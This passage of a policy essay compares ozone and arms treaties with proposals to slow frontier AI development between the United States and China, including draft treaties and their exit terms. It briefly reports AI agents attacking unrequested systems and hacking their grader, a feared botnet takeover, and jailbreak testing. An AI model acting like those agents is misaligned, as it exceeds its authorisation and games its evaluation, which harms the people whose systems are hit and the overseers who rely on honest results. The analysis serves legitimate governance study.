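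But DeSombre reports that many substitutes for CFCs at first sold for five to ten times the price of the chemicals they replaced. DuPont, the largest American producer, had stopped looking for most substitutes around 1980 and started again in 1986, when international limits looked likely. The treaty guaranteed a market for anyone who found a good replacement. Clean energy has become much cheaper too, but more slowly, and governments encouraged it mostly through their own policies.

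The ozone treaty's trade penalties were easier to apply than a climate treaty's would be. A customs officer can stop a shipment of CFCs or a refrigerator that contains them, but cannot tell from a sheet of steel how much carbon dioxide its maker released. Members never had to impose the ban on trading these goods with non-members, because the threat was believable.

The costs were also easier to predict under Montreal than under Kyoto. Article 5 closed the list of countries eligible for extra time by 1999, and donors knew roughly which factories they would have to convert. Countries on the list had the same duty as the others, but a later deadline. Kyoto's list determined which countries had a limit at all, so countries left off it, such as South Korea and Qatar, could become rich and remain exempt. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger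 2010) examines why China and India ratified the protocol and warns against expecting to repeat its success elsewhere.

Arms limits also differ from the ozone treaty in that a trailing state's growth can threaten the leader, which makes it riskier for the leader to grant extra time or pay for new technology. When China used more CFCs during its ten extra years, Americans lost a little ozone but were no less able to defend themselves. If Japan had received ten years to build battleships up to the American level, it could have used them against the United States.

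Cheating also matters less than it would in an arms agreement, for the same reason. By industry estimates in the 1990s, smugglers had supplied up to 20% of the CFCs in use, and the treaty survived. A government that found a similar share of warheads had gone undeclared would probably consider leaving an arms agreement. CFCs were also useful only for their practical applications, so a country with a good substitute lost almost nothing by giving them up, whereas a state that gives up a weapon loses power over its rivals.

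The extra power stations that a climate treaty allows a trailing country don't directly threaten the leader, but they can support industries that make that country a stronger economic and military rival. China's growth since 1997 has made it a stronger rival to the United States, which is one reason an American government would find Kyoto's terms even harder to accept today than the Senate did in 1997. This difficulty would be greater for limits on AI.

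## The 2026 proposal to slow AI and the replies to it

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, a leading American AI company that makes the Claude models. In September 2026 he proposed that companies in democracies, and eventually China, improve their models more slowly. Chinese critics replied that the plan would protect the American lead, and American politicians said that slowing down would give it away.

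### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results if left unchecked.

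The other reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that was evaluating them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought this could cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

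His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because of legal obstacles.
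3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as this is possible and they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately, and Amodei asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies.

The pacing Amodei proposed is less strict than a freeze. He wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", only taking enough time to make models safe and to let outsiders confirm that they are. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. With current models, he argued, even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

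He also wrote that coordinated pacing would buy this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". To protect that lead, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them. He also called for action against smuggling and against remote access to data centres outside China, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. According to People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), Amodei predicted that these measures would widen the lead significantly over the next three to five years, the period when he thinks AI will matter most in geopolitics.

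In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build it first. He outlined American legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and would not make new frontier models generally available until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

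Anthropic therefore slowed down a little without waiting for its competitors. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A delay that short doesn't show whether a leading company would give up its position for safety.

### Beijing's reply

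China's foreign ministry answered on 14 September, two days after the first essay. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He called for open and inclusive development.

The commerce ministry had made a harsher charge, accusing the United States of pursuing "technological hegemony and computing power monopoly". Stan treats this as an answer to Amodei, but Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) dates it to 9 September, three days before Amodei's essay. The ministry was responding to American claims that Chinese companies were training their models on the outputs of American ones on an industrial scale, a practice known as distillation. It said that distillation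 was common and that American companies did the same with Chinese models. Thus, before anyone asked Beijing to consider a slowdown, it already saw American AI policy as an attempt to hold China back.

Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted by People's Daily Online, made the most specific criticism. Xiang called the essay contradictory because it said that pacing AI development globally would need China's cooperation, yet advocated restrictions on chips, computing power and models to slow China down. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised a similar problem in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). If the United States wants China's help with frontier safety while restricting its access to frontier compute, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

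It is too strong to say that keeping chip controls on China contradicts seeking an AI agreement with it. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union while negotiating arms limits with it. But the Soviet Union could build its own missiles, and the embargo was not meant to decide how many it had. The chip controls restrict the main input to the capability that an AI agreement would limit. And if they stay in place whatever China agrees to, the United States can't offer to relax them in return for China's consent.

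Several critics thought Amodei's motives were commercial. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Anthropic wanted protection from Chinese open-source models, which are cheaper and improving quickly. Boris Babic of the University of Hong Kong called the essay an attempt "to hang on to a vanishing market lead" (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). Anthropic would gain from weaker Chinese competition, which is a reason to be wary of its case for chip controls. This has less bearing on the safety case for slowing down, because a slowdown would also restrict Anthropic.

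Beijing may still take the danger seriously. The head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told Forlini that Xi Jinping wanted a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models. The objections in the public replies were about who would gain from a slowdown, and they do not show whether China would accept one on other terms.

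### The American objection

President Trump rejected the proposal just as quickly. He wrote that "whoever wins AI, wins", and that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would mean losing the competitive edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought that companies should be accountable for what they build, but that staying ahead was important. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports Johnson's and Bessent's remarks.

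Reagan also argued in 1982 that a freeze would favour the other side, but he believed the Soviet Union was already ahead, whereas Johnson and Bessent feared losing a lead they thought the United States still had.

Johnson was arguing against a moratorium, which Amodei had not proposed, but Johnson's worry also applies to a slowdown. Amodei accepted it, telling CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down.

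The Chinese experts in Qi's article see little difference between the two American camps. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that American companies want everyone else to slow down while they keep running. Both camps want to keep the lead, as Ma says, but they disagree about whether the United States can slow down without losing it. That disagreement strongly affects whether any agreement is possible.

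### How large the lead is

The most common measures of the American lead give very different impressions.

| Measure | United States compared with China |
|---|---|
| Performance of the best models, Stanford's 2026 AI Index | 2.7% ahead |
| Time for Chinese models to match American ones, Epoch AI | About 7 months |
| Share of known large AI computing clusters, Epoch AI, 2025 | About 75% against 15% |

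Stanford's figure, which Qi cites, makes the two countries look almost level. Stanford has based this annual comparison on Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers and choose the better one. Arena turns these choices into ratings like those of chess players. If the best American model has a rating of 1,500, a gap of 2.7% is about 40 points, which means that people would prefer its answer to the Chinese model's about 56% of the time. The percentage means little, since adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink it without changing how often either model won. Many of the questions are easy enough for both models to answer well, so the ratings can be close even when the models differ greatly on hard tasks.

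Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index and measures how long Chinese models take to reach a level American models have already reached. Since 2023 the lag has averaged about seven months, ranging from 4 to 14. This measure is easier to interpret, but it averages past gaps and includes only models that outsiders can test. If Anthropic holds back its strongest models, as it said in November it would, public comparisons will understate the American lead.

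The gap in compute is much larger. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* calls compute the most important ingredient for frontier models and says democracies have a substantial lead in it. A ratio of five to one is hard to attribute to the limits of Epoch's data, though its clusters were only a fraction of the world's total and their location doesn't show who uses them, because Chinese companies can rent chips abroad. Bessent, who has an interest in saying so, thinks China's own chips are "probably many years behind".

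A country can have a fifth of the compute and still be only seven months behind. Companies use much of their compute to serve customers and run experiments, and matching a known result usually takes fewer experiments than finding it first. Distillation also helps the country that is behind. But compute affects what each country can do next, so a small gap between models today could grow quickly if progress comes to depend on running huge numbers of AI agents.

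Whether a limit appears to hurt or help China therefore depends on how the lead is measured. By Stanford's measure, the lead is small and could soon disappear, so a limit that preserved it would deprive China of a good chance to overtake. By the compute measure, China might fall further behind without an agreement, and a limit could prevent that.

### Which terms each side has in mind

Some critics say the agreement would give China the lead, and others say it would keep China in second place. Both cannot be true of the same agreement, and a simple calculation shows that the critics are assuming different terms.

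Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and both countries would otherwise advance at the same rate. The table measures the gap in months of progress at today's pace. The reduced speeds are only illustrative.

| Terms | American speed | Chinese speed | American lead after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | Full | Full | 7 months |
| Only American companies slow down | Half | Full | 1 month |
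| Both slow down equally | Half | Half | 7 months |
| Both slow down, and tighter chip controls slow China further | Half | A quarter | 10 months |

Johnson and Bessent have the second case in mind, and they are right about it because China would catch up in the fourteenth month. Xiang has the fourth case in mind, and is right that China would then fall further behind while keeping its side of the agreement.

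In the second step of Amodei's plan, companies in democracies would slow down before China has agreed to anything, and chip controls are supposed to keep China from catching up in the meantime. If the controls also halved China's speed, the lead would stay at seven months. The controls are Amodei's answer to the American objection, but they are also what the Chinese critics object to most, so tightening them to reassure Washington would make the plan less acceptable in Beijing.

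An equal and verified slowdown would largely meet the American objection without tighter controls. But China would still be seven months behind, and at half speed it would need fourteen months to match today's American models. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal.

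Such a threat might work, but it would weaken the claim that China had freely consented. New chip controls that Washington imposed purely as pressure would not count towards China's no-agreement baseline. The controls that began in October 2022 do count, because the United States adopted them years before anyone proposed this slowdown and would probably keep them even without a slowdown. The distinction is hard to apply, since Washington can give a security reason for almost any restriction on chips.

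### What Trump and Xi agreed

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments announced an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the two official texts nearly match, though the American one calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

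The dialogue is part of the two countries' trade talks. China's commerce ministry names Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng as the dialogue's leaders in an account carried by 华尔街见闻, *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* (2026). They held a first round during the talks of 20 to 23 September and planned another by the end of November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

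The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not take major military action autonomously (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer and includes only Xi's call to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. Xi and President Joe Biden had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

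None of these measures limits how fast either country develops AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump used the same gathering to oppose global regulation that could restrict the technology. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Washington was therefore doing much of what Amodei had recommended for holding China back, but had not adopted the accompanying limit on its own companies' speed.

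The entrenchment objection hardly applies to the incident channel the presidents agreed to, because the channel does not require the trailing state to stay behind. Each side also benefits if the other reports an accident promptly, which probably made the channel easier to accept than a limit on the pace of AI development. The channel may also build some trust, but slowly. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit strategic weapons.

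### Countries far from the frontier

Most countries have no frontier AI company and little prospect of one. A few months' difference between American and Chinese models matters less to their governments than whether they can get good models, chips and trained people at an affordable price.

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI by consensus, one drafted by the United States and one by China. Both called for helping developing countries gain access to the technology, and more than 140 states sponsored the Chinese one. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration with wider access to AI as a central theme. These texts show that many governments want AI diplomacy to widen access to the technology, although they don't commit anyone to pay for anything.

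China has tried to speak for these countries. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, provisionally based in Shanghai, which China presents partly as a way to help developing countries build their own capacity. People's Daily Online cites the 2026 conference as further evidence of China's active role in AI governance. Xi has also called for a governance framework among developing countries and presented China as a pioneer of open-source AI.

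China has its own reasons for this, since wider use of Chinese models brings it customers and influence, but its offer is useful. Qi quotes an analysis by the bank JPMorgan which found that several Chinese models released in the summer of 2026 came close to the best American models and were free to download and much cheaper to run. A hospital or start-up that has downloaded such a model can keep using it whatever the American and Chinese governments later agree.

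How a slowdown affected these countries would depend mainly on its terms. If it limited only the training of the most powerful new models, they would keep the models they have and benefit from any reduction in the danger, since a botnet that took over the internet would harm them too. But negotiators might also restrict the release of downloadable models, because a developer cannot recall one that turns out to be dangerous. Countries that depend on such models could then lose access to better ones under an agreement they had not signed.

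They also have little influence over the rules. A UN advisory body found in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) that 118 countries, mostly in the developing world, took part in none of the seven non-UN international AI governance initiatives it examined. The dialogue between Bessent and He does not include these countries either.

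## Draft AI agreements, their exit terms and their effect on the lead

The talks between Washington and Beijing have not produced any limit on AI development, but researchers outside government have described what one could look like. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025, and the AI Futures Project published a scenario called Plan A in July 2026. The draft treaty would leave the United States with the best existing models but stop it from building better ones. Under Plan A, the United States would share its methods with China and keep an advantage in chips.

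### The 2025 draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China prevent superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which might take decades. The paper defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

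Their main limit applies to training, the process in which chips use huge amounts of data to build a model. The limit is based on the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, in a training run. New runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times the upper limit, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times. By outside estimates, the largest runs of 2025 took several hundred times the upper limit.

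Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, they would take about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and about four years to reach 10²⁴, so a single hidden cluster just under the limit would be of little use to someone trying to cheat.

The draft would also ban research that advances general AI, because a limit on computation alone would gradually stop working. Better methods have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two thirds each year. Scher and colleagues would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

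### What the ceiling does to the American lead

The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would preserve part of the U.S. lead, although they write that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". The draft limits new training but lets companies go on using the models they already have, so for existing models it is a standstill. American companies would keep models that took far more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and Chinese companies could not legally train equivalents. In the earlier example of 100 units against 60, by contrast, a common ceiling of 50 on what each may hold would end the lead by bringing both down to 50.

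The ceiling removes the main benefit of having more chips, the ability to train larger models. A training run at the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP costs roughly a million dollars in chip rental, which companies in either country can easily afford. If training methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, an ability that now takes 100 times the limit would come within it after a little more than four years, and the American lead would fade. But the research ban is meant to prevent that improvement, so the better it worked, the longer the existing American models would remain unmatched. China could reasonably ask to train models up to their level before the limit takes effect.

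The United States would also keep its chips and could use them to run more copies of existing models. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the American lead in AI clusters fragile because of limits on electricity, permits and public support. The gap in chip production is wider. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

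The American advantage in talent is less secure. According to *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and governments could try to call some of them home.

If the treaty collapsed, the country with the most chips, the best models and the most experienced researchers would probably restart fastest. Scher and colleagues considered a more drastic option, decommissioning the chips and their supply chain, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI. This is sensible for users, but it leaves the United States with the better chance of a successful breakout.

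Another weakness of the draft is that it mostly controls training. Scher and colleagues, who wrote it, warn that if somebody trains an AI that can do much of the work of AI research, governments will also have to control how people use models. This weakness has become more serious since 2025. By September 2026, Amodei thought models were already speeding up AI research. Running such models on a large stock of chips could extend the American lead without any training run above the ceiling, unless inspectors noticed the research.

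### Who would run the treaty and end it

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council governing the agreement, and could later admit others. Countries that joined might receive security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that stayed out would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and possibly sanctions. If a non-member tried to build superintelligence, members could take stronger measures to disrupt the work. Scher and colleagues think this pressure is necessary because a deal between only the two leading countries would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

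This treaty's duties would be more equal than those in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since the two most powerful members would have the same training ceiling as everyone else. But smaller countries would consent less freely. India could refuse the Non-Proliferation Treaty and still run a nuclear programme, whereas a country that refused this treaty would lose access to the chips it needed for AI.

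The draft sets no end date, and its limits would remain until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest signs of this that include several years of success in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and expert consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. They also suggest strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored development project. If the Council had to agree unanimously that these conditions held, a member satisfied with its frozen position could keep asking for more evidence.

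### How Plan A divides the lead

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents its recommendation, Plan A, as a story about the coming years. In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without government action, but the United States and China make a deal in about 2029 and delay it until 2040.

According to hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, countries first declare their computing facilities and stop training new models. After long negotiations, they resume training under joint rules. The initial stop holds each country at its current position, so the United States could tolerate drawn-out negotiations more easily than China could.

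The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, describes the next steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries each move nearly all their AI chips into data centres that the other's auditors can inspect. They cap model capabilities and raise the cap for both sides at the same time. In the mid-2030s they pause when AIs are about as capable as the best human experts, and use those AIs to work on alignment. They move on to superintelligence in 2040, or later if alignment is still unsolved.

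The plan would also require companies to publish how they train their models, but not the finished models or their customers' conversations. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, calls this "a serious concession to China". He says the United States would give up its lead in algorithms but lock in "a bit of a compute advantage". He has no firm view on how large that advantage should be and leaves it to bargaining.

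Plan A therefore sets the same limit on model capability for both sides but divides the chips unequally. Alexander calls the result an "enforced tie", which describes the models better than the countries, because the number of chips determines how many copies of equally capable AI each side can run. If the United States had twice as many chips, it could put roughly twice as many expert-level AIs to work in its companies, laboratories and armed forces. If both stocks of chips then grew at the same rate, the ratio would stay the same but the absolute gap would widen.

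The two concessions also differ in what happens if the deal fails. Kokotajlo expects the world could have 10 or even 100 times as much compute by then, so a new race would be much faster than the one the deal stopped. Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", under which each country can destroy the data centres the other built after the deal. The chips might need regular codes from the rival country to keep working. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada. Each country could then threaten to seize the other's data centres, and the owner would destroy the chips first.

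If this worked, both countries would return to roughly the chips they had before the deal, with the United States ahead. But the United States could not take back the methods it had published. China would therefore know more after a failed agreement than before it, which is a good reason for China to sign and for Washington to hesitate. Kokotajlo assumes, however, that Chinese intelligence already obtains most of these secrets. If so, the United States would give up less by publishing them.

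*Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, an article from the research group Forethought, points out another danger in publishing. Companies would have to publish even algorithms that the participating governments judged too dangerous to use, and a country that broke the deal could start using all of them almost at once. Destroying the new data centres would limit how fast that country could advance, but it would still have the algorithms.

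### What everyone else receives

Other countries join the two leaders in a body called the Consortium. Alexander says they follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to AI and a share of the wealth it produces. He describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" and says including them is a nice gesture but not strictly necessary. Kokotajlo gives a larger role to countries with AI programmes or parts of the chip supply chain, but admits the scenario glosses over how much power each would have.

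This is a better material offer than the one in the 2025 draft. Publishing the methods would also let companies elsewhere catch up if they could buy enough chips. But a promised share of future wealth is worth little unless somebody can enforce the promise, and observers would have no vote to enforce it with.

### Whether Plan A leaves room for a bargain

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a common danger does not settle a dispute about relative power. Beijing would be attracted by access to American algorithms and time to catch up, but those are the terms Washington is most likely to reject. If the United States kept a decisive advantage, Beijing would see the deal as containment.

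This is the most serious objection to Plan A, but it doesn't show that no deal is possible. The two governments may value algorithms and chips differently, so they could trade concessions on one for concessions on the other. Naval negotiators made such an exchange in 1922, when they traded battleships against bases. Whether a similar exchange is possible for AI depends partly on what each side expects to happen without a deal. Kokotajlo thinks China's leaders probably believe time is on their side, and will want an agreement only if they take the danger seriously or conclude they can't catch up. He guesses that the United States is less likely to want one, because it is ahead.

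*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that China is unlikely to come to see itself as losing. China is behind in AI models but leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity production, and might not accept such an invasive agreement over an eight-month gap. One of the plan's authors conceded in reply that China would have much less reason to sign if it were catching up or did not see why a few months mattered.

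The same critic objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, American regulators want to ban a new Chinese training method that Chinese regulators think is safe. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a mutual ban. In general, the countries ban whatever a majority considers unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout". The author replied that even this would improve on the present, and that critics were welcome to propose something better. That is a fair reply, but the lack of a procedure is still a serious problem for a trailing state, because if clout decides where the ceiling is and when it rises, the rules will reflect the leader's existing power.

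The threat of mutual destruction deters both sides equally only if they depend equally on what they would lose. The critic suggests that China might destroy everyone's new compute because the Chinese economy relied on it less. Friedman adds that exposed data centres could tempt either side to strike first during a false alarm, and that Canada and Mongolia have their own interests.

Inspection may also be harder for the country under export controls. Epoch AI found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia. Kokotajlo notes that if Beijing doesn't know where such chips are, it can't prove that it isn't hiding them.

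Even the plan's supporters estimate about a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, according to Friedman. The terms for ending it therefore matter nearly as much as the terms for starting it.

### Finke's exit conditions

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks what should happen before governments raise or remove a limit on training compute. He assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed an agreement like the 2025 draft, and that none of them can remotely shut down another's chips. He reviewed arms control and environmental treaties and found none that defined success and ended when the parties achieved it.

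Finke judges a possible exit condition by four criteria. The most important is accuracy, meaning that the condition reflects whether the danger has really fallen, even when companies try to satisfy it only on paper. The second is sovereignty, meaning that a state has a plausible way out if its view of the risks changes. The third is verifiability, meaning that everyone can tell whether the parties have met the condition. The fourth is a successful precedent.

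| Exit condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed term | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

An agreement with no exit condition could still end by general consent. A fixed term is easy to verify but unrelated to the danger, and companies could spend its last months preparing to race. A right of individual withdrawal protects governments, but they may disagree about whether an event was extraordinary enough to justify using it. An exit condition based on progress in safety is closest to what the parties care about, but it is also the hardest to define.

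Finke illustrates the difficulty with tests of whether people could make an AI system produce harmful output. Paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. The choice of testers can therefore determine whether a system appears safe.

His recommendation combines several of these options. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

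A party could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke is thinking of a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips to match the leading signatories and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a signatory would have time to leave and stay ahead. But this reasoning works best for a country that already has large data centres. If the United States withdrew, it could begin a very large training run as soon as the notice ended, while China might still be building. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up, which would deprive a trailing signatory of its strongest means of protest.

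### Whether a trailing state could trust the experts

The new organisation would also judge whether the parties had met its conditions, so its membership matters. If each of the 32 NATO members and China appointed one expert, China would have one of 33 seats. Even a more balanced panel would depend on American companies for much of its evidence, because they own the most advanced models.

American influence could distort the experts' decision in either direction. They might declare AI safe when American companies were ready to race, or keep asking for more research while Washington was content with its frozen lead. Even if most of them were honest, Beijing would have trouble telling real caution from a strategy to hold it back. A trailing state therefore has good reason to rank verifiability above accuracy, contrary to Finke. It may prefer a crude test it can check to a better one that relies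 on somebody else's judgement.

Finke's plan gives China some protection, because the parties must accept the conditions and the agreement ends after five years unless they act. China could reject terms that seemed designed to keep it behind. But once China had accepted the wording, the organisation would decide whether the conditions had been met. Finke also allows a variation in which only some signatories need to approve the next phase. If China were not among them, it would have no veto over the wording either.

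A trailing state should not trust an exit that depends on experts chosen mainly by the leader. It could more reasonably trust a panel that let each side bring its own testers and gave both sides equal weight, as the ozone fund's committee does for rich and developing countries. Researchers from other countries could hold the deciding votes, but many of the leading ones have ties to American companies. A balanced panel could also deadlock. If deadlock ended the limits, a country that expected to win a race would have a reason to block agreement. So would a country that liked its frozen position, if deadlock kept the limits in place.

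## How long a lead lasts when both sides pause

An AI freeze without a trustworthy exit could go on for years, but the leader's advantage may not last that long. The entrenchment objection assumes it would, as it roughly did under the battleship ratios, which held Japan at 60% while they applied. But a country that stops training better AI models can keep adding the chips it would need to train them. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models such a pause between two countries, in which the leader's AI stays ahead but the leader has less and less time to respond if the other country cheats.

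### Two ways to catch up

Gan measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI automates machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The trailing state advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, which means picking up methods the leader has already discovered. Its progress each month is

*a* × *c* × *p* + *δ* × (*F* − *B*)

where *F* is the leader's capability and *B* is its own. The first part is its own research: *a* is its initial speed, *c* is the growth in its research capacity, and *p* is the help it gets from its own AI, which makes research ten times as fast at the top of the scale as at 0. The second part is diffusion, which closes a fixed fraction *δ* of the gap each month.

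Four terms describe the lead:

- The **capability gap** is the distance between the two on the scale, *F* − *B*.
- The **calendar lag** is how long ago the leader was where the trailing state is now.
- The **catch-up time** is how long the leader could stand still before the trailing state drew level.
- The **response window** is how long a country has to discover and answer a secret advance. If the trailing state is the one cheating, the window is its catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart.

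The catch-up time can be longer than the lag because diffusion slows as the gap closes. Suppose the trailing state is six months behind but keeping pace, so that each month it makes one month of the leader's normal progress, 0.2 through its own research and 0.8 through diffusion. If the leader halts, the gap shrinks to about 1.9 months of progress in six months. By then diffusion adds only 0.25 a month, so closing the rest takes another six months. When the trailing state's research speed is constant, the catch-up time is ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*, where *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader halts and *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Here *u* is 4 and *δ* is 13.3%, which gives 12 months.

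Gan's full example, in which research accelerates, is similar. Gan assumes that the trailing state is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that halts alone, and calculates that 81% of the trailing state's initial progress must then come from diffusion. The two assumptions are based on AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead of China and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. With the same catch-up time, the simpler formula would put diffusion's share at 94% for a four-month lag and 58% for an eight-month lag.

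### The same lead gives less warning

When both countries pause, they stop research on capability and continue research on safety. The capability gap stays the same, but in Gan's example compute doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. A trailing state that later breaks the pause starts with the models it had when the pause began, but with more chips.

| Month of the pause when the trailing state breaks out | Months it needs to catch up |
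|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 |
| 6 | 10.25 |
| 12 | 8.61 |
| 18 | 7.10 |
| 24 | 5.74 |

After two years, the same lead gives the leader less than half as much warning, so the trailing state has more bargaining power when the agreement comes up for renewal. But the trailing state stays behind as long as it keeps its promise, and until then it can use its growing ability to catch up only as a threat.

The threat may also be weaker than the table suggests. Gan assumes that a trailing state wins something decisive by passing the leader's frozen models, perhaps because it can use its temporary advantage at once. But breaking out does not help the trailing state if what matters is reaching the top of the scale first. Even if it cheated from the first day and the leader waited out a full 36-month pause, the leader would still get there first, in month 39.6, because at the same capability the trailing state's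 own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace. The leader's more durable advantage is therefore its research capacity, and the entrenchment objection is right that the pause leaves the ratio between the two countries' capacities unchanged.

### When monitoring costs too much

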